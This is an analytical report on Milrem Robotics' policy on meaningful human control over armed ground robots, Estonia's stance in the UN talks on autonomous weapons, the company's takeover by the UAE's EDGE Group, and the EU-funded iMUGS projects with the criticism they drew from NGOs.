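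More broadly, PAX worried that the industry would arrive at autonomous weapons by small steps, none of which had to look like a decision to build a killer robot. Companies were building systems that could work in larger numbers, for longer and over wider areas, with less remote control by people. Slijper thought loitering munitions were the closest to crossing the line into autonomous weapons, and expected competition to push less responsible companies over it unless governments banned such weapons first.

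Milrem has since developed its products in the direction PAX described, adding satellite control and software that lets one person manage several vehicles. Both changes have obvious military uses, and neither clearly breaks the policy.

PAX returned to the arms industry in *When algorithms go to war*, a report written with Privacy International, a British group that campaigns on privacy and surveillance. The report profiles technology giants, the world's five largest arms producers, and Anduril and Palantir. Milrem is not included, but this doesn't clear the company, because the two groups deliberately chose the biggest firms and did not aim to be exhaustive. One of their general complaints is that companies have been eroding their own ethical commitments. The 2019 rating, now seven years old, still seems to be the main NGO verdict on Milrem's weapons policy.

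NGOs also ask for more than they did then. In June 2026 Privacy International (2026) called on companies to stop making or servicing autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. Milrem would meet that demand if it kept to its policy. But Privacy International also wanted companies to stop supplying any AI for the use of force until international rules and effective safeguards exist, and to investigate the human rights risks of their military work. Milrem promises neither in its policy, and the first would be very hard for a company that sells command software for armed robots.

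### The pledge as an argument

Put together, the policy and Milrem's 2019 answers to PAX make a short argument:

1. Milrem forbids the development of any system that can fire without meaningful human control.
2. Its partners and clients accept the same rule.
3. So Milrem does not contribute to autonomous weapons.

The first premise is hard to test because Milrem does not define "meaningful". The policy does not specify a minimum time for an operator to decide, a limit on how many armed vehicles one person may supervise, or whether a veto is enough. It also does not provide for audits, penalties for a breach or anyone to rule on doubtful cases. It would be odd to expect one company to settle a threshold for governments, which have failed to agree on one after nine years of formal talks, but Milrem only needs a threshold for its own products. It could start by stating whether the Slinger anti-drone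 gun on a THeMIS can ever fire without an operator's approval.

QinetiQ's policy bans systems that can fire "without human intervention", in a sentence almost identical to Milrem's except for those last words. The different ending makes a large difference to what is banned. The two companies had worked together on TITAN, so Milrem may have borrowed the sentence and changed its ending.

The two endings rule out different weapons. QinetiQ's wording rules out a gun that fires by itself while an operator watches, ready to stop it, because the gun fires without human intervention. Milrem could allow it by arguing that the operator has meaningful control. An operator who presses a button whenever the software recommends it has intervened, so QinetiQ's wording allows that arrangement. Milrem's wording would forbid it if "meaningful" requires some understanding of the target. QinetiQ's test is easier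 to check, but Milrem's is more demanding if the company interprets it strictly. Arquus told PAX that it applied both tests, requiring meaningful control at all times and ruling out any weapon that could open fire autonomously. Milrem could adopt the same formula without waiting for the UN.

The second premise has weaker support. Milrem's policy shows that the company demands commitment from its clients and partners, but not that they have given it. Milrem had assured PAX that its partners shared its values, but PAX rated Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, the firms behind the Javelin test on TITAN, as high concern because they worked on relevant technology and had no clear policy on keeping meaningful human control. Milrem could fairly reply that a Javelin gunner picks the target, or that the two firms were QinetiQ's partners on that test. Even so, their weapons were on a modified THeMIS, and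 PAX found no written evidence that the firms shared Milrem's values.

Clients are even harder to hold to the rule. Ukrainian units may modify their vehicles on arrival, and an army at war is unlikely to ask a supplier's permission before adding a gun or new software. Milrem could refuse spare parts or future sales to a client that broke the rule, but its policy does not mention this.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would be too strong. The ban is on developing certain systems, and a company can contribute to a weapon without developing it. A customer could buy an unarmed THeMIS, mount a gun and add another firm's targeting software. Milrem would then have supplied the vehicle for an autonomous weapon without breaking its rule. Any maker of general-purpose vehicles, including trucks, faces this problem, so it would be unfair to treat it as proof of bad faith, but it is a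 good reason to put limits into contracts.

In 2019, PAX called on companies to include three safeguards in their policies. It wanted an ethics committee to assess each new project, meaningful human control to be an integral part of design and development, and contracts, especially with defence ministries and other arms makers, to state that the technology may not be used in lethal autonomous weapons.

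Milrem's policy partly meets the second request, because it makes human control a "rigorous requirement" for every platform and payload, but it gives no method for checking a design. Milrem also demands commitment from clients and partners. This could be a contract clause, but Milrem does not describe it as one. The policy does not provide for an ethics committee. QinetiQ had one in 2019 that wrote the company's policy on unmanned systems, which the main board then approved.

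Milrem's fullest public reply to this kind of doubt is still its statement to PAX. The company said its "clear position" was that human control "should always be maintained over all defense systems, including weapon systems", and that its research and development followed this position. It does not seem to have explained since what it would count as too little control.

### Estonia's position at the UN

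Estonia's government has been more explicit than Milrem about what human control is for. Estonia (2019) told the UN expert group that humans must retain ultimate control and responsibility when armies use force. But it did not think that a separate rule of international law required human control, which it called "a practical means" of ensuring that the use of force complies with the law. On this view, people need as much control as it takes to use a particular weapon lawfully in a particular place. A gun that shoots down missiles might need very little supervision over open sea but would need a lot in a town.

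The delegation used this reasoning against the claim that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate because a machine cannot tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. It was "puzzled" by the claim because the law binds states and people, not weapons. For the delegation, the relevant question was whether an operator can use the weapon in line with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, and a state must be able to answer yes before deploying it. Commanders and operators may then rely on the weapon only if they are confident that it will not lead to breaches with the settings chosen and in the situation they face.

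This is a good answer to the idea that a machine breaks the law by itself. But it relies heavily on the commander's confidence, which can be misplaced, particularly when software behaves differently in unfamiliar surroundings. The predictability requirement that Human Rights Watch wanted back in the UN text would have helped with this problem.

According to Idarand, by 2023 Estonia belonged to a group of states that considered existing law sufficient, with non-binding additions if necessary. It wanted any definition to focus on the functions that people hand over to a weapon, such as selecting and engaging targets, and to give less weight to navigation. That suits Milrem, because a self-driving kit would then raise few legal questions. Idarand, who had worked at the Estonian foreign ministry since 1993, acknowledged that many Estonian companies work on military robots, loitering munitions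 or swarms, and that new rules would affect all of them. Idarand also argued that restrictions could give less democratic adversaries an advantage, a serious worry for a country that borders Russia. Commercial interest may have shaped Estonia's position, but there were security reasons for it too.

In 2025 Estonia joined ten other states, including the United States, Britain, Poland, Latvia and Lithuania, in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapon systems. Their full title, as listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, refers to prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law". So Estonia was now willing to propose written prohibitions, though the title suggests that they would mostly spell out what existing law already forbids. Eleven other European states, including Finland, Sweden and Germany, submitted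 a separate paper that year on the "human element", which Estonia did not sign.

Meanwhile the expert group's Dutch chair was assembling a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of talks. Under the version in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), states would refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. For other autonomous weapons, it relied on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" is close to Estonia's idea that the right amount of control depends on the weapon and the situation.

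Estonia nevertheless stayed out of the main push to turn the draft into a treaty. In November 2025 Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper on behalf of 44 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. The 44 included Finland and Sweden but not Estonia. Estonia was also absent from the list that Brazil read out for a similar statement on 31 August 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 47 supporters for that statement, a few more than Brazil named in the room, so Estonia could have joined late. Automated Decision Research counts 76 states in total that favour negotiating on the text, 70 of them parties to the convention.

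The draft discussed that day would have treated Milrem's products differently from one another. It described a lethal autonomous weapon as one or more weapons, with integrated technology, that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the operator. It excluded systems for which people choose the specific target or group of targets. A THeMIS with an ordinary remote weapon station would therefore fall outside the description, as would a self-driving cargo vehicle. An anti-drone gun that selected and shot drones without approval might fall within it. France argued that the description covered weapons for destroying objects as well as for killing people, while the United States wanted to add the words "with lethal force", which could have made it unclear whether anti-drone guns were covered.

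According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the expert group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a definition. Because the group worked by consensus, Estonia must at least have chosen not to block the report.

The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the text. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The members agreed to develop new rules within two years but left open whether they would be binding.

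*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night of the meeting. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three the members had reduced this to a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The meeting's Swiss chair called this a significant achievement in a divided world, while Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk. Both have a point. Any member can still veto a binding rule, so a treaty by 2028 looks unlikely unless Russia changes its position.

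Neither account of that night mentions Estonia, and it would be unfair to count the country among the states that blocked a treaty. The result still allows what Estonia wanted in 2023, existing law with non-binding additions, and is also compatible with the draft articles of 2025.

### Is Milrem stricter than Estonia?

On paper, Milrem's policy is stricter than Estonia's 2019 position. An engineer might, for example, propose a robot gun that selects and fires on armoured vehicles without human approval, for use on a stretch of border that civilians have left. Under Estonia's reasoning, the gun could be lawful if commanders had good grounds for confidence that it would hit only military targets. Milrem's policy has no exception for lawful use, so the company could not develop the gun if nobody had meaningful control over its shots.

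The difference disappears if Milrem takes "meaningful" to mean "enough to obey the law". The policy allows this reading because it presents human control alongside a commitment to the core principles of international humanitarian law. A commander who chose the area, the hours and the type of target in advance would then arguably have meaningful control, and Milrem could build the gun without breaking its policy.

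In one respect, Milrem's ban is broader than what some humanitarian groups want in a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends that the UN draft also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, but it would still allow some autonomous weapons to attack targets that are military by nature. Milrem's policy does not distinguish between shooting at people and shooting at machines. Read literally, it applies to an automatic anti-drone gun as much as to a sentry robot. If the company wants to sell a gun that fires at drones by itself, it will have to explain how a person controls the shots or narrow the ban.

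Estonia's version assigns duties more specifically. The state must assess the weapon before deployment, and the commander and operator must assess the situation before relying on it. Milrem can change its policy at any time, but international humanitarian law binds Estonian soldiers regardless. Milrem could show that its promise adds something to that law by stating whether it would refuse to build the border gun.

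## Who controls the company: Emirati ownership and European Union money

Milrem's promise about human control is a company policy, so whoever controls the company can change it. EDGE, which belongs to the government of the United Arab Emirates, has controlled Milrem since 2023. Yet Milrem has also led two large robotics projects that the European Union pays for almost entirely, under rules meant to keep defence knowledge under European control.

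### iMUGS, the first EU project

Milrem and the European Commission signed the grant agreement for iMUGS (integrated Modular Unmanned Ground System) in December 2020. The money came from the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, a two-year, €500 million forerunner of the European Defence Fund (EDF). Milrem led 13 organisations from Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Germany, France, Spain and Belgium. They included the French companies Safran and Nexter, the German companies Diehl and Krauss-Maffei Wegmann (KMW), and smaller specialists in radio, cybersecurity and swarming.

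Some reports overstate the grant by giving the project's whole budget instead. Fiorenza's *Milrem-led consortium receives EU grant to develop European standard unmanned ground system* puts it at €32.6 million, and the "$40 million grant" in American coverage is the same total in dollars. The seven governments were contributing €2 million of the budget, which leaves €30.6 million, or 94 per cent. This is consistent with the European Commission's *EDIDP* (2022), which puts the EU's contribution at over €30 million, or around 93 per cent.

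The partners wanted a common modular architecture, meaning shared technical standards for robots and the equipment they carry. An army could then put one maker's radio and another's camera on a third maker's vehicle without redesigning any of them. The partners used THeMIS as the reference vehicle, which probably gave Milrem a head start even if competitors can use the same standards.

The partners held demonstrations in all seven countries. At Versailles in late 2022, French soldiers used three THeMIS vehicles for resupply, casualty evacuation and reconnaissance with automatic object recognition. The Finnish partner Insta showed swarming there, but only in a video from a simulator. The partners had already shown swarming on more basic unmanned vehicles, and that December they demonstrated it with THeMIS at the Lehnin training area near Berlin, according to Stronell in *EU's iMUGS programme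 conducts final technology demonstration*. Several THeMIS scouted an area as an autonomous swarm, then screened German troops and brought them supplies while the troops attacked a village. This was much closer to a swarm than one THeMIS following another, though Insta probably supplied the software, since it had presented the simulation at Versailles.

People still set the task at Lehnin. According to EDR Magazine's *The IMUGS I project*, they used a screen in an armoured command post to send the vehicles a digital order specifying the mission, the area, and the vehicles and sensors available. At the last demonstration, near Madrid in April 2023, two modified THeMIS worked in a swarm without an operator's involvement, according to C4ISRNet's *Milrem hails conclusion of EU robotics program amid security review* (2023). When the project ended the next month, Milrem had a new owner, and the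 Commission was still deciding whether the company should have been in the project.

### The sale to EDGE

Milrem's shareholders before the sale included KMW, Väärsi and private Estonian investors, some of them employees. They kept minority stakes when EDGE took majority control, according to EDGE Group. Väärsi said that Milrem had been looking for money to expand and that EDGE offered the best chance of international growth. EDGE wanted Milrem's technology and a base in northern Europe. The two companies announced the deal on 15 February 2023, just before the IDEX arms fair in Abu Dhabi, and did not disclose the price.

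*EU scrutinizes Emirati takeover of Estonian robotics firm* (Sprenger, 2023) quotes a defence ministry official as saying that the Estonian government had only a few days' warning of the sale. The European Commission also learned of the deal that month. Estonia's parliament had passed a law in January to screen non-EU investors who acquire 10 per cent or more of a company in a sensitive field, but it took effect only in September, so the defence ministry had no role in reviewing the sale. Milrem's spokesman pointed to the government's Strategic Goods Commission, which controls exports rather than ownership. A sale seven months later would probably have needed the government's approval, but there is no evidence that the companies timed the deal to avoid the new law.

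The EU barred companies controlled by a non-EU country or entity from the programme that funded iMUGS, unless the company's home government guaranteed that foreign ownership would not harm the EU's security interests and that project information would stay in the EU. The rules were strict enough to keep even American companies out of technology-heavy programmes, according to Defense News' *Estonian firm's takeover by Emirati group tests joint EU defense rules* (2023).

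The most obvious danger was that EDGE would obtain knowledge that European taxpayers had paid for. A less visible danger was that a majority owner can steer a company's investment and choice of markets without seeing confidential information. Milrem's partners also had a reason not to object. Industry insiders told Sprenger, on condition of anonymity, that some European arms makers might see EDGE as a way into Arab markets.

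Milrem's spokesman told Defense News that the company had set up legal barriers to prevent EDGE from obtaining confidential know-how from EU and NATO projects. He said the parties had negotiated the sale with the requirements of those programmes in mind. Martin Jõesaar, the Estonian official responsible for iMUGS, saw no obstacle to Milrem joining later EU projects as long as it kept them clearly separate from its owner.

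The Commission opened its assessment in March and cleared Milrem in July. "The guarantees presented by Estonia make Milrem compliant," an EU official said in *EU issues verdict over Edge Group's takeover of Milrem Robotics* (Gosselin-Malo, 2023). iMUGS had already finished, so the decision mainly affected any projects Milrem wanted to lead next. The takeover was also the first case of an outside owner acquiring a key company while it was leading a major European robotics project.

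The official did not explain what Estonia had guaranteed. Väärsi said the Commission had now assessed Milrem's "very strict internal policies", but did not describe them. Neither said whether directors appointed by EDGE are barred from discussions of EU projects, who enforces any such rule, or what happens after a breach. A guarantee from Estonia is more credible than one from Milrem, because Estonia relies on its EU and NATO allies for its defence and has much to lose by misleading them. But the guarantee deals with information and security. EDGE can still influence who runs Milrem and what it develops, and Estonia's export controls limit only where the products go.

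### iMUGS2

Stronell reported in *'iMUGS II' to be larger and better funded, but delay confirmed* that the follow-on project had slipped by a year, to the EDF's 2024 programme. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 24.9.2025* (2025) lists a maximum EU grant of €49,999,962.95 for the project, or 91 per cent of its €54,895,060.73 costs. It was the second-largest of the 60 grants in that decision. A rival bid led by the Spanish company Sener also met the criteria but went onto a reserve list for lack of money.

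The EDF has the same exception for foreign-controlled companies as the earlier programme. Only eligible bids could win, so Milrem must have satisfied the Commission that it qualified for the exception, probably because of Estonia's guarantees. The award decision does not specify whether Estonia renewed the 2023 guarantees or wrote new ones.

The consortium has grown to 29 partners from 15 countries. It has kept all its original partners, and the newcomers include the weapon-station makers FN Herstal and Kongsberg, the Polish arms maker Huta Stalowa Wola and FFI, the Norwegian institute whose self-driving THeMIS struggled in dense forest. *iMUGS Consortium Secures European Funding* (2025), the consortium's press release, promises "combat-ready" ground robots to support soldiers on foot. The partners will also work out how an infantry battalion could use such robots with drones, and extend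 the common architecture so that armies can add self-driving functions to older vehicles, including crewed ones.

The project runs until 2028 and is due to include field tests and a trial with military units, according to the Czech Technical University's *Integrated Modular Unmanned Ground System 2 (iMUGS2)*. Raul Rikk of Milrem has spoken of a future European unmanned battalion, according to The Baltic Times' *Europe’s Largest Unmanned Ground Systems Development Programme Launched in Brussels* (2025).

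It is not clear how much of this work will involve weapons. A March 2025 headline listed under EDR Magazine's *iMUGS2* described Milrem as "looking forward to armed UGVs" from the project. PESCO's *Integrated Unmanned Ground System (iUGS)* (2025) describes a parallel project among EU governments, led by Estonia, and lists fire support among the robot's possible roles. "Combat-ready" could also describe an ammunition carrier. Still, with FN Herstal and Kongsberg taking part, the partners will probably do more weapons work than they did in iMUGS.

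At the launch, the consortium promised to strengthen Europe's "technological sovereignty", according to ASDNews' *European Consortium Launches iMUGS2 to Advance Interoperable Unmanned Ground Systems*. A company controlled by a Gulf state is an odd choice to lead such a project. The arrangement can still work if the guarantees hold, because the other 28 partners will share in what the project produces. But the EU would be in a weak position if EDGE lost interest in Milrem or resold it halfway through.

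EDGE's business in Europe extends well beyond Milrem. In June 2026 it launched EDGE Europe, a French-registered company that it calls "fully European", with a head office in Paris and a factory in Bordeaux, according to Breaking Defense's *UAE’s EDGE Group launches European arm out of Paris* (2026). French registration alone should not make the company eligible for the EDF, because eligibility depends on who controls it. The National's *Abu Dhabi's Edge Group opens European base to fuel global expansion* (2026) reported that EDGE had signed a deal with Spain's EM&E and planned to work with Safran. Both are iMUGS2 partners, so the anonymous insiders of 2023 seem to have been right about the commercial attraction.

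### Ukraine as a test of ownership

In December 2023, ten months after the sale, Milrem signed a cooperation agreement with Ukraine's state arms industry at a forum in Kyiv. They planned to build combat, engineering and casualty evacuation versions of THeMIS in Ukraine. This was awkward for the owner because the UAE calls itself neutral in the war, and Vladimir Putin visited Abu Dhabi that same month. In *Estonian military robot maker weighs production in Ukraine*, Gosselin-Malo (2024) thought a final decision on production would probably need Abu Dhabi's approval.

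The plan was still in place a year later, when Janes reported that the plant was to build the 200 vehicles Milrem hoped to have in Ukraine by the end of 2025. No public report shows that the plant has opened. The known supply lines run from Tallinn and, since 2026, the Netherlands.

Nobody has produced evidence that Abu Dhabi blocked the plant, though it might have. Simpler explanations are that Russia bombs Ukrainian arms factories and that the Dutch government was paying for vehicles that a Dutch company could assemble.

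The armed vehicles are a better test, because lethal aid is harder to reconcile with neutrality than vehicles that carry casualties and cargo. Milrem was under Emirati ownership when it announced its first armed THeMIS for Ukraine. In June 2026, according to Janes, Milrem and the Ukrainian firm Frontline Robotics showed a THeMIS with a remotely operated shotgun mount for shooting down drones. If Estonia is right that Russia ordered the arson in Tallinn, Moscow did not treat Milrem as the property of a friendly, neutral country.

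Emirati ownership has not visibly stopped Milrem from arming Ukraine so far. This is weak evidence of Milrem's independence, because European governments were paying and EDGE stood to profit. The UAE would have more reason to intervene if Russia pressed it directly, or if a ceasefire made Russia a possible customer again.

### EDGE and "ethical partnerships"

Under its ethics policy, Milrem works with partners and clients who commit to the same values. Milrem should apply that rule to EDGE first.

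EDGE makes missiles and drones, and its HUNTER SP loitering munition is among the weapons Milrem lists for THeMIS. EDGE is also far larger than Milrem. Army Recognition (2026) put its new orders for 2025 at $7.96 billion and its backlog at $20.4 billion. None of this breaks the principle, because Milrem's policy does not condemn missiles or drones, and a person can still choose a loitering munition's target.

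The principle requires a commitment, but the available evidence does not show that EDGE made one. Milrem's public assurances about the sale concerned intellectual property and did not include a promise from EDGE to keep meaningful human control over its own weapons. An EDGE spokesperson declined to comment to Defense News on the takeover.

France's armaments directorate signed a cooperation framework with EDGE in June 2026, according to Zawya's *EDGE and DGA ink cooperation framework*. Milrem could cite this as evidence that European governments consider EDGE a respectable partner, which would be a fair reply to anyone who thinks Emirati ownership is disqualifying in itself. But France was looking for industrial cooperation, and the agreement does not show how EDGE's weapons select their targets or which customers EDGE would refuse.

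The principle is also hard to enforce against EDGE. Milrem can drop a supplier that breaks its rules, but it cannot drop its majority shareholder, which could replace Milrem's managers and have the policy rewritten. The principle therefore gives outsiders little protection in the relationship where Milrem has the least power. The simplest remedy would be a published commitment from EDGE covering its own weapons as well as Milrem's.

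### What the EU refuses to fund

The EDF regulation, adopted in April 2021, bars funding for the development of anything international law prohibits. Nor may the fund pay for work on lethal autonomous weapons if people have no "possibility for meaningful human control" when the weapons choose and attack human targets. The EU can still fund early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The law firm CMS listed the exclusion among the rules in force in 2026.

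The wording changed during drafting, according to *The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024), a paper for Article 36, a non-profit that works to reduce harm from weapons. The Commission's first draft mentioned such weapons only in the preamble. The European Parliament then proposed to exclude any lethal autonomous weapon without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets. The final text added "the possibility for", the limit to strikes against humans and the two exceptions.

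Each addition makes the ban narrower. A gun arguably offers the possibility of control if it has a mode in which an operator approves every shot, even if soldiers always let it fire by itself. The ban would not cover an automatic anti-drone gun on a THeMIS, because the gun shoots at machines and perhaps also because it is a defensive countermeasure. A gun that fires by itself on armoured vehicles is harder to classify, because those vehicles usually have people inside. Milrem's own policy has none of these qualifications, so the company has promised more than the EU requires.

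Turek nevertheless considers the rule a step forward. It was the first binding international act to address autonomy in weapons explicitly, and all 27 member states voted for it, including some that had opposed the term "meaningful human control" elsewhere. Estonia had told the UN in 2019 that human control did not need a separate legal rule. Its vote does not quite contradict that position, because the EDF rule restricts only what the EU pays for, and any member state can still develop such a weapon with its own money.

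Turek also says that the exceptions, and how officials interpret them, need closer study. She thinks weapons that target people pose dangers even when someone can control them. She recommends that EDF officials explain in international talks how they apply the test.

The main check takes place before the grant. Applicants assess their own project, stating which functions of a weapon would be autonomous and whether AI could make it indiscriminate. If the AI is meant to support human decisions, they must explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important ones. The Commission and independent experts then screen the proposals, look more closely at those that raise serious ethical issues and write any conditions into the funding agreement. This process applied to iMUGS2 but not to the first iMUGS, whose grant predated the regulation, though Milrem said at the time that the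 earlier system would be under "meaningful human control".

### Objections to the money

Most criticism from peace groups is aimed at the fund and would apply whoever led iMUGS2. The European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT) objected in 2018, when the Commission proposed the EDF. In *The European Defence Fund will merely benefit the industry*, it warned that the EU would subsidise controversial weapons, which states would then use or export according to their own interests.

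ENAAT developed the case with the Transnational Institute, a research and campaign organisation in Amsterdam, and the Dutch group Stop Wapenhandel. Akkerman, Brunet and colleagues (2022), in *Fanning the flames*, argued that arms companies had helped design a fund from which they would profit. Nine of the 16 members of the fund's advisory group came from arms companies, arms research institutes or an industry lobby. The researchers also called the ethical self-assessments a "box-ticking exercise" and reported that the EU Ombudsman's office was concerned about the lack of detailed checks against international law.

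The complaint about self-assessment is strong, because applicants have an interest in describing their projects as harmless. It is somewhat weaker against the EDF than against the earlier programmes the researchers examined, since outside experts now screen the answers. But the public has little means of judging how strict those experts are. ENAAT criticised the secrecy again in *The European Defence Fund* (2025), describing the fund in the subtitle as an "opaque use of public funds".

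There is much less criticism of iMUGS by name. Akkerman and colleagues included it among three projects they considered controversial for combining unmanned systems with AI, but added that the available information was "still too vague" for final conclusions. They also classified it inconsistently, as a "disruptive combat system" in one table but among tools for either defence or combat in the overall classification. They thought every EDF project should count as controversial, so the label does little to distinguish iMUGS from the others.

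Their search for public information may have missed some. In August 2021 they searched online for each project's name with "EDA project", referring to the European Defence Agency, and found nothing for iMUGS. But ASDNews' *iMUGS Consortium Demonstrated Manned-Unmanned Teaming Capabilities, Led by Milrem Robotics* (2021) had appeared on 30 June. The search term was a poor fit because the Commission, rather than the agency, had awarded the iMUGS grant. A press release from the consortium would not have answered their ethical questions, but it did make some information about the project public.

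The European Commission justifies the money on grounds of security and cooperation. Its *European Defence Fund* (2025) presents the 2024 projects as part of Europe's plan to be ready to defend itself by 2030, and the Commission praised iMUGS for bringing together civil and defence companies from seven countries. A shared architecture could save money and let allied armies use each other's robots. Without one, systems from different makers need purpose-built software to connect. The consortium also says that robots can reduce casualties, limit collateral damage and ease the mental load on soldiers.

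The claim about casualties is convincing for supply runs and evacuation, where a robot takes a soldier's place on a dangerous road. It is less certain for armed robots, because a commander who risks no soldiers may be more willing to attack. Collateral damage depends on how well the operator can see and understand the target, and the consortium's promise does not address this. The Commission could answer part of the NGOs' criticism by publishing the iMUGS2 ethics review, including any conditions on weapons, with technical secrets removed.
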